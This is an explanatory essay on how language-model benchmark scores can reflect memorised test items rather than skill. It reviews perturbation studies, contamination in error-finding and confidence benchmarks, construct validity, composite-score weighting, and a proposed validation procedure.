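Testers can keep the numbers in a question small so that difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to explain wrong answers. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The question was asked in several versions with different numbers, none above 7. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. Scores did not vary this way on control questions, such as how many siblings Alice has, so the models could read the numbers and add them. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better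 on average, but their scores still varied widely between versions.

Such swings show that a model does not apply one rule to every version. They are weaker evidence that it memorised a particular version, because a bad shortcut can work for some numbers. If Alice has 3 brothers and 2 sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers will be right.

### Adding an irrelevant clause

*GSM-Symbolic* also included a set called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one example, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly applied the 10%. Its accuracy fell from 92.7% on the ordinary variants to 77.4% on GSM-NoOp, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, which are far larger drops than chance would explain.

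Drops in accuracy after a supposedly irrelevant clause is added to a question may still be false alarms. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones. Accuracy on these dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose added clause it judged truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a question which added that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets later turned out to be worth two points. On the remaining questions, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

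The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024. Its loss disappeared when the ambiguous clauses were removed, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Many of the original errors may have been reasonable attempts to use information that seemed relevant. However, a set of 117 questions could miss a small loss, and filtering may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. A second model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero.

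### Changing a condition

Changing a number in a problem leaves the method intact, so a model that has memorised the method can still succeed. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two modified versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The simple version still needs the original method, but a small edit in the hard version makes that method fail. Both versions have new answers, so a model that recalls the old answer gets no credit.

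In one problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups, 10 of them in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices work and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

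| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The interval for o1-mini's 15.8-point drop on the hard versions, calculated as before, is about 10 to 21 points, so the drop is not chance. But Huang, Guo and colleagues designed the hard versions to require more advanced mathematics, so the drop, like that on the altered problems in *X-RAY*, does not measure memorisation alone.

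The wrong answers are more informative. Huang, Guo and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. In some cases, a model gave the result required by the original problem, although the prompt did not contain that problem. Difficulty alone can hardly explain such an answer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and 20 errors per model are too few for a precise estimate.

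MetaMath-13B is a clearer case because its results include a control for difficulty. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from the MATH dataset's training set and 115 from its test set. On the training problems, a simple change cut the model's accuracy from 32.3% to 7.3%, a drop of 25 points with an interval of about 17 to 33. On the test problems, the same kind of change raised accuracy slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the changes had made problems harder in general, accuracy should have fallen on both sets.

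### Training on known puzzles

All these methods have to infer what was in a model's training data. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by training a model on chosen items and then testing it on those items, on altered copies and on new ones. This measures the effect of that training, but not whether the model's earlier training data included similar items.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "At least one of us is a knight". Ben must be a knight and Ann a knave. If Ben instead says "We are both knights", the roles swap. A small change to one statement can therefore change the answer while the principle for solving the puzzle stays the same.

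Their memorisation score multiplies accuracy by the share of solved puzzles that the model no longer solves after a small change:

Memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and then fails 30% of those 80 when they are changed, it fails 24 puzzles it had solved, and its score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Like the transfer ratio, this score needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that solves almost no puzzles will score near zero however many of them it fails after the change.

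Ordinary errors can raise the score too. Suppose a model has memorised no puzzles and solves each one, original or altered, with a probability of 80%. By chance, it will fail the altered versions of 20% of the puzzles it solved, and score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With a probability of 60%, it would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the same as in the first example. Comparing the score on puzzles from the training data with the score on new ones helps separate memory from such errors.

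Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of characters. GPT-4o mini solved nearly all the puzzles it was trained on. The scores were generally higher on trained puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on trained puzzles with eight characters. Changing a statement reduced the models' performance more than changing the names or reordering the statements. The models failed almost completely when the puzzle defined knights as liars, but the usual meaning of "knight" could explain this more than memorised puzzles do.

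### Why memorisation and generalisation coexist

The same models also became better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of characters usually improved accuracy on puzzles with a different number. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-character puzzles, giving it only the answers. Its accuracy on new eight-character puzzles rose from almost zero to 52%, which it could not have achieved by recalling the training answers.

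As Llama was trained, its memorisation score rose, even though it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles when they were changed. In a hypothetical example, a model early in training solves 40 of 100 puzzles but fails 60% of those when they are changed, so it solves 24 only in their original version. Later it solves 95 and fails 40% of those after the change, so it solves 38 only in their original version. Its memorisation score rises from 0.24 to 0.38, but the number of puzzles it solves in both versions also rises, from 16 to 57.

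Training does not distinguish between deriving an answer and recalling it, so a network can learn to do both. Learning a procedure that works on many puzzles reduces errors on all of them, and storing individual answers reduces the errors that remain. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that Llama used a procedure on some puzzles and stored answers on others. Using Llama's internal activity, a simple classifier could partly predict which of the puzzles Llama had solved it would still solve after they were changed, with an AUROC of 0.70.

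Training on answers alone gave Llama information that it would need for reasoning. After training, a classifier could use the activity in the model's middle layers to separate true from false statements about a puzzle almost perfectly, and much better than before. This does not show that the model used the information to reach its answers.

Evidence that a model has memorised a test is a reason to distrust its score, but the model may still have the skill being tested. Its accuracy on new problems of matched difficulty is a better measure of that skill.

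## Testing whether the scores measure more than memory

Memory can also raise scores for finding errors, stating confidence and abstaining, because most of the tests use published questions. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear how much language models monitor and regulate their own work and how much they only imitate doing so. To settle this for a particular score, a tester needs evidence that the score measures the ability it is named after, which is called construct validity.

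### What a grader can remember

In one faulty solution to the pen problem, step 2 is 23 × 3 = 66 and the final answer is 18. A model could grade this solution from memory in three ways.

A model might remember that the answer to a problem is 15 and reject any solution that ends in another number. This would make nearly all its verdicts correct on grade-school problems, because few solutions to them reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the model then guessed at random which of eight steps contained the error, its MR-Score would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.125 ≈ 0.24, without any credit for explanations. That is slightly more than Phi-3 scored on MR-GSM8K.

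The model might instead remember the standard solution, with its intermediate results of 84 and 69, and look for the first number that doesn't match. When Srivatsa and colleagues put reference solutions in the prompt, one model's rate of locating first errors in GSM8K solutions rose by more than 12 points, which gives an idea of how much a remembered solution could help.

Finally, the training data might contain the annotated solution itself, so the model can recall "step 2" as the label. Training on other annotated errors, by contrast, can teach a real skill, but it can also teach a model where errors usually occur in a particular test.

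New problems with new errors would expose all of this. For example, a tester could write a problem in which a coach has 9 boxes of 14 balls and gives 4 balls to each of 27 players, leaving 126 − 108 = 18 balls. Giving 27 × 4 as 98 and carrying the mistake forward produces a faulty solution that ends in 28. The test should also include the correct solution, so that a model can't do well by rejecting every solution. The table gives invented step accuracies for two models.

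| Material | What the model could remember | Model that relies on memory | Model that checks the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problem and published faulty solution | Answer, solution and error label | 70% | 60% |
| Published problem, newly planted error | Answer and solution | 50% | 60% |
| New problem, newly planted error | None of these | 30% | 60% |

The first model scores higher than the second on the published test but finds half as many errors on new material. Its drop from 50% to 30% is the clearer evidence that it relied on memory, provided the new problems are no harder, because the same procedure produced the errors in both sets. Its drop from 70% to 50% could partly mean that planted errors are harder to find than the original ones.

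### Contamination and training in MR-GSM8K

Zeng and colleagues describe MR-GSM8K as robust to contamination, citing their results across many models. Those results show that a model can do very well on GSM8K and badly at grading GSM8K solutions, so remembering answers is not enough for a high score. They don't show how much memory adds to a score, because Zeng and colleagues did not compare published problems with new ones or train a model on the test.

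The backward questions offer limited protection against memorization, because a model that has memorized the original question has also memorized the hidden input. In the pen problem, that input is the number of packs the teacher bought, 7. The annotated solutions are also public, which makes the scores of later models harder to trust.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether training for the task would help. They had GPT-4 write training examples by planting an error at a random step in correct solutions from GSM8K's training set and analyzing it. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed only a little over 40% of wrong solutions in the benchmark, but experts found over 90% of a sample of the training examples it wrote accurate. Planting an error is easier than finding one, which makes new tests easy to produce. The labels still need checking, since GPT-4 once replaced 8/3 with the equal value 2 and 2/3 and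 called it an error.

They trained Llama-2-70B on the GSM8K training set plus about 5,000 wrong and 4,000 correct solutions with these analyses. Its MR-Score was 10.5 out of 100, compared with 1.3 for MetaMath-70B, which has the same base model but no training in grading. The trained model located 20.8% of first errors and explained 6.3%. It rejected 73% of wrong solutions and 68% of right ones, so its verdicts were close to chance. Many of the errors it located and explained were in code or backward solutions, although its training contained neither, so some of what it learned did transfer.

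Zeng and colleagues take the low score as a sign that a model cannot master the task through simple training, though they concede that developers could optimise for their benchmark like any other. One training run on an old model can't show how far that optimisation could go. Rahman and colleagues' small model, Scout, outperformed much larger ones at finding mistakes in agent runs, which suggests that training on annotated errors can achieve a good deal more.

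### Confidence in familiar problems

Remembered answers can also improve a confidence score. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of 100 questions and answers them correctly with 100% confidence. It answers each of the other 60 with 60% confidence and gets 36 right. Its AUROC on the whole test is (40 + 0.5 × 36) / 76 ≈ 0.76, but on the 60 unfamiliar questions it is only 0.5. The model can distinguish answers it remembers from answers it doesn't, but this would not raise its AUROC on a new test where it had memorised none of the answers.

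Kale (2026), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argues that memorised problems also lead models to overrate what they can do. The experiment covered science, technology, engineering and medicine. Each model wrote 34 tasks per field that it claimed to be able to solve, and a second prompt had it confirm the claim. Kale then made three altered versions of each task in these steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced technical terms with equivalent ones from the same field.
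2. Google Translate put the instructions into German, Spanish or French.
3. A program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered any lists whose order didn't matter.

Experts removed versions that had become harder. The model then had to either answer each remaining version or declare it beyond its abilities. The MIRAGE score is the share of those versions that it declared beyond its abilities, averaged over the tasks.

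| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

These large reversals show that the models' claims about their own abilities were unstable. Kale infers that the original claims came from memorised solutions, but the experiment doesn't test that, and nobody checked whether the original tasks were in the training data. The final prompt also differed from the ones that produced the original claims, and Kale doesn't report how often models rejected the unaltered tasks under that prompt. If GPT-4o rejected most of those too, the alterations would explain little of its reversal.

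The scores also don't account for whether the answers were right. A model that could solve both versions but rejected the altered one would be underconfident about the altered version, not overconfident about the original. Kale's other measure, SKEW, is the share of version pairs on which a model's claims disagree. It doesn't help, because some of its published values are impossible. For example, Mistral's MIRAGE score of 0.96 in science means its SKEW must be at least 0.48, but the published figure is 0.34.

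A stronger design deliberately changes where a model's competence comes from. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, from the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, does this by using smaller models, degrading part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short, storing its parameters at lower precision, or supplying evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence.

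For example, if a manufacturer used to sell pens in packs of 10 and now sells them in packs of 12, a model trained on the old catalogue may confidently say 10. A model that never saw a catalogue has no figure to be confident about, and a model with the new catalogue in its prompt can read the right one. If leaked test questions work the same way, a model that remembers the test completely could look better calibrated than it is, and one that half remembers it could look worse.

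### Separating four kinds of error

A wrong answer by itself doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact, had learned a false one, reasoned badly or ignored an instruction. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with 9,448 questions in 65 tasks, each meant to test one kind of failure. The table gives the error rates of the two best of the 24 models.

| Kind of error | Example | How PRISM tests for it | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
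|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Inventing the price in a school's private catalogue | Recent news, private information, invented entities and specialist facts | 6.35% | 12.80% |
| Wrong knowledge | Stating that a gross is 120 | Obscure facts, common misconceptions and easily confused names | 13.80% | 16.31% |
| Reasoning | Subtracting 23 pupils from 84 pens | Problems that include all the necessary facts | 19.68% | 17.19% |
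| Instructions | Writing a paragraph when asked for only a number | Limits on length, format, language and wording | 15.77% | 10.85% |

Supplying all the facts for a reasoning problem is a good control, because a wrong answer then can't be due to a missing fact. However, the solution may still be in the model's training data, since some of PRISM's reasoning problems come from well-known competitions. The split between missing and wrong knowledge is a weaker control, because it depends on the model as well as the question. A news story from 2025 tests missing knowledge only if the model's training data ends before the story appeared. Wu and colleagues therefore chose stories from March to November 2025, but they could not rule out contamination in models whose developers don't disclose training cutoffs.

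PRISM also uses "hallucination" more broadly than most work does. Its hallucination rate is the share of marks a model loses, so a true answer that exceeds a word limit can count as a hallucination.

A training experiment gives some evidence that the four scores measure different things. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked GSM8K solutions. Its error rate on mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, while its error rates for missing knowledge, wrong knowledge and instructions rose by 18, 24 and 27 percentage points. If all four scores reflected one general ability, they should have moved together. But training on a single style of answer might also have made the model worse at following any other format, which would raise the other three rates without affecting what it knew. Specialised mathematics models showed a similar problem on MR-GSM8K, where they kept solving problems they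 were supposed to grade.

### Two abilities, two methods

Psychologists' standard way to check whether tests measure separate abilities is to measure each ability with at least two methods and look at how the scores correlate. The table gives invented correlations across a group of models for two abilities, finding errors and knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong. For each ability, models choose from a list in one test and write a free response in the other.

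| | Errors, list | Errors, free | Confidence, list | Confidence, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, list | 0.90 | | | |
| Errors, free | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Confidence, list | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.88 | |
| Confidence, free | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The numbers on the diagonal are test-retest reliabilities, the correlations between a test's scores on two occasions. Convergent validity means that two methods of measuring the same ability agree, and here they correlate at 0.70 and 0.65. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree much less, and here they correlate at 0.12 to 0.30.

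If the two tests that use lists correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.30, the scores would mostly reflect skill at choosing from lists. Models that did well at picking out errors from a list would also do well at choosing a confidence level from a list, but not necessarily at finding errors in free responses.

The highest correlation to expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the two error tests, this limit is √(0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.87. If both reliabilities were 0.50, the limit would be 0.50. A low correlation can therefore mean that the tests measure different abilities or that at least one of them is mostly noise.

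### Prompt effects that look like ability

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, apply this approach to language models. They treat any observed result as a sum:

Observed result = effect of the ability + effect of the method + random error

The gap between two models' scores can depend heavily on the prompt, and a leaderboard that uses one prompt for every model doesn't account for this. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Seed-OSS-36B by 7.3 points when Pandit and colleagues asked for just the first error, and by 29.2 points when they asked for a verdict on every step. Most of the lead under the second prompt therefore comes from that prompt's effect on the two models.

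Sakhawat and colleagues propose measuring such effects with a paraphrase instability score. A tester gives the model several wordings of the same question, represents each response as a point in space, and calculates the points' average distance from their centre. A score of 0 means that the wording made no difference. A model that always gave the same false answer would score 0, so the score doesn't measure whether the responses are right.

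The geometric part of the framework doesn't apply to most tests of meta-reasoning. Sakhawat and colleagues exclude arithmetic, formal logic and computer code, because a tiny change to the text, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, completely changes the result. Their paper also contains no new experiments. The basic equation still applies to error-finding scores, but estimating its parts takes several prompts for each ability and several runs of each prompt.

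### Which parts of a composite score add information

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) introduced RQEval, which has six parts, and examined how the parts were related. They tested seven models on four datasets, giving 28 sets of scores.

| Part | What it measures | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same answer in three runs | 0.93 |
| Efficiency | Right answers in few tokens | 0.92 |
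| Robustness | Right answers that stay right after rewording | 0.63 |
| Stability | Similar reasoning traces in three runs | 0.57 |
| Local coherence | No contradiction between consecutive sentences | −0.08 |

Some of these correlations are built into the scoring. A wrong answer gets no credit for efficiency, and only questions that the model first answered correctly count towards robustness.

Consistency and efficiency have a correlation of 0.874, but controlling for accuracy gives a partial correlation of only:

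(0.874 − 0.928 × 0.917) / √((1 − 0.928²) × (1 − 0.917²)) ≈ 0.15

Almost all of their relationship therefore comes from accuracy. The same adjustment lowers the correlation between robustness and efficiency from 0.57 to −0.03.

In an earlier version of RQEval, faulty marking made the parts look more independent. The software accepted "5" as correct if it appeared inside "25", and it treated two wordings of the same answer as inconsistent. When Şenol and colleagues corrected these errors, the parts became strongly correlated, and most of the differences between rankings under different weights disappeared.

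Local coherence was the only part with no significant relationship to any other. Şenol and colleagues conclude that it adds information that accuracy doesn't capture. It may, but a score that was only noise would also be unrelated to the other parts. Phi-2 had the highest coherence of the seven models (0.86) and the lowest accuracy (43%). A one-sentence response automatically gets full marks for coherence. The response in which the model subtracts pupils from pens and then recalls 15 might well score well too, since its sentences don't openly contradict one another. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar automatic scores correlated at most 0.453 with human judgements. Having people rate the same traces would show whether the coherence score measures anything useful here.

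*The Metacognitive Probe* tested eight models on a five-part test. Two of the parts measure whether confidence tracks correctness, one with 24 numerical questions and the other with 12 factual ones. If both measured the same ability, models that did well on one should do well on the other, but the published scores for the two parts have a correlation of about −0.52. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to slightly positive, but the scores show no sign of convergent validity.

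Gemini 2.5 Flash is the extreme case, with 88 on the numerical questions and 41 on the factual ones. The size of this 47-point gap, which the paper presents as its main finding, means little because the two parts use different scales. On the numerical part, a model whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy gets about 50. The factual score is based on the Brier score, minus up to 30 points for confidence that varies too little. However, Flash's confidence on the factual questions was almost constant, so users could not have used it to spot errors.

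Marking errors also widened the gap. The software rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". Flash scores about 67 under the published formula before the deductions. Accepting those two answers would raise this to 83, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 88, though more lenient marking might raise Sonnet's score too.

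The evidence on reliability is mixed. Some models gave identical output in 40 repeated runs, and for the others the correlation between runs was 0.93. Those runs all used the same questions, so they don't show that a model would score similarly on different questions. For 69 human participants, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 on the factual questions and at most 0.13 on the other four parts. Alpha measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

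One part failed a check for discriminant validity before publication. It was supposed to measure whether models know the limits of their knowledge, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those on ARC-Challenge, a science test. The author, Oliveira, replaced the questions. Only four of the ten new questions clearly separate strong models from weak ones, and the paper excludes this part from its main conclusions.

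### How weights reverse a ranking

PRISM's overall score is the unweighted average of the four error rates, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on this score. The next table shows the overall score with other weights.

| Weights | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.90% | 14.29% |
| In proportion to the number of questions | 14.53% | 14.41% |
| 40% each for reasoning and instructions, 10% each for the two knowledge rates | 16.20% | 14.13% |
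| 10% each for reasoning and instructions, 40% each for the two knowledge rates | 11.61% | 14.45% |

Weighting by the number of questions is as natural as weighting equally, and it puts Gemini first. The last two rows are more useful to a user because they show that Claude is better when facts matter most, while Gemini is better when reasoning and instructions matter most.

Leaving a part out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 81.4 to 81.0 on the average of all five parts. Without the part on the limits of knowledge, Sonnet leads by 82.0 to 80.75. RQEval's rankings are more stable because most of its parts rise and fall with accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks above DeepSeek-V3, by 0.662 to 0.657, only under the weights for small devices, which give efficiency half the total.

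### A validation procedure

The following checks would show how much of a score depends on memory and whether the rest measures the intended ability. Researchers have run most of these checks on at least one score, but only a few on each of MR-GSM8K, PRISM, RQEval and *The Metacognitive Probe*.

1. **Write fresh items.** The problems, solutions and errors should all be newer than the model's training data, and the tester should keep them private until testing ends. PRISM's recent news and invented entities partly meet this requirement, as do the recent competition problems in Hard2Verify. MR-GSM8K uses published questions.

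2. **Match the difficulty.** Fresh items should be as hard as the published ones, and for error-finding tests the errors should be equally hard to spot. Zhang and colleagues did this for ordinary accuracy with GSM1k, using human solvers and models older than the original test. A similar check for MR-GSM8K would need graders that are older than its annotations.

3. **Control for accuracy.** A tester can compare models with similar accuracy or use partial correlations, as Şenol and colleagues did. For confidence, Servajean and Servajean adjusted for task skill by dividing meta-d′ by d′. Neither adjustment removes the effect of remembered questions, so this step can't replace the first two.

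4. **Contaminate a model on purpose.** The tester trains one copy of a model on annotated solutions from the test and another on the same number of similar solutions from elsewhere. Suppose the first copy then locates 75% of errors in the leaked solutions and 42% in fresh ones, while the second locates 40% in both. Leakage has added 35 points to the score on the published test and at most 2 points of usable skill. Xie and colleagues trained models on known logic puzzles in this way, but they measured only whether the models could solve them. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions, but used questions from outside the test, so their experiment measured the effect of practice. None of the four benchmarks has had this check.

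5. **Repeat the runs.** Each model should take the test several times, with different prompts and with a second set of questions of the same kind. RQEval uses three responses per question, and *The Metacognitive Probe* repeats identical questions. Neither has tried a second set of questions.

6. **Predict errors in a different task.** Among models with similar accuracy, those with higher scores should leave fewer mistakes uncorrected in other work, such as repairing software. Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had Scout choose among an agent's attempts, which raised the agent's success rate. That shows that one model's ability to find errors was useful, but not that error-finding scores predict which models make fewer uncorrected mistakes. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, a model's score on one set of confidence questions did not even predict its score on the other.
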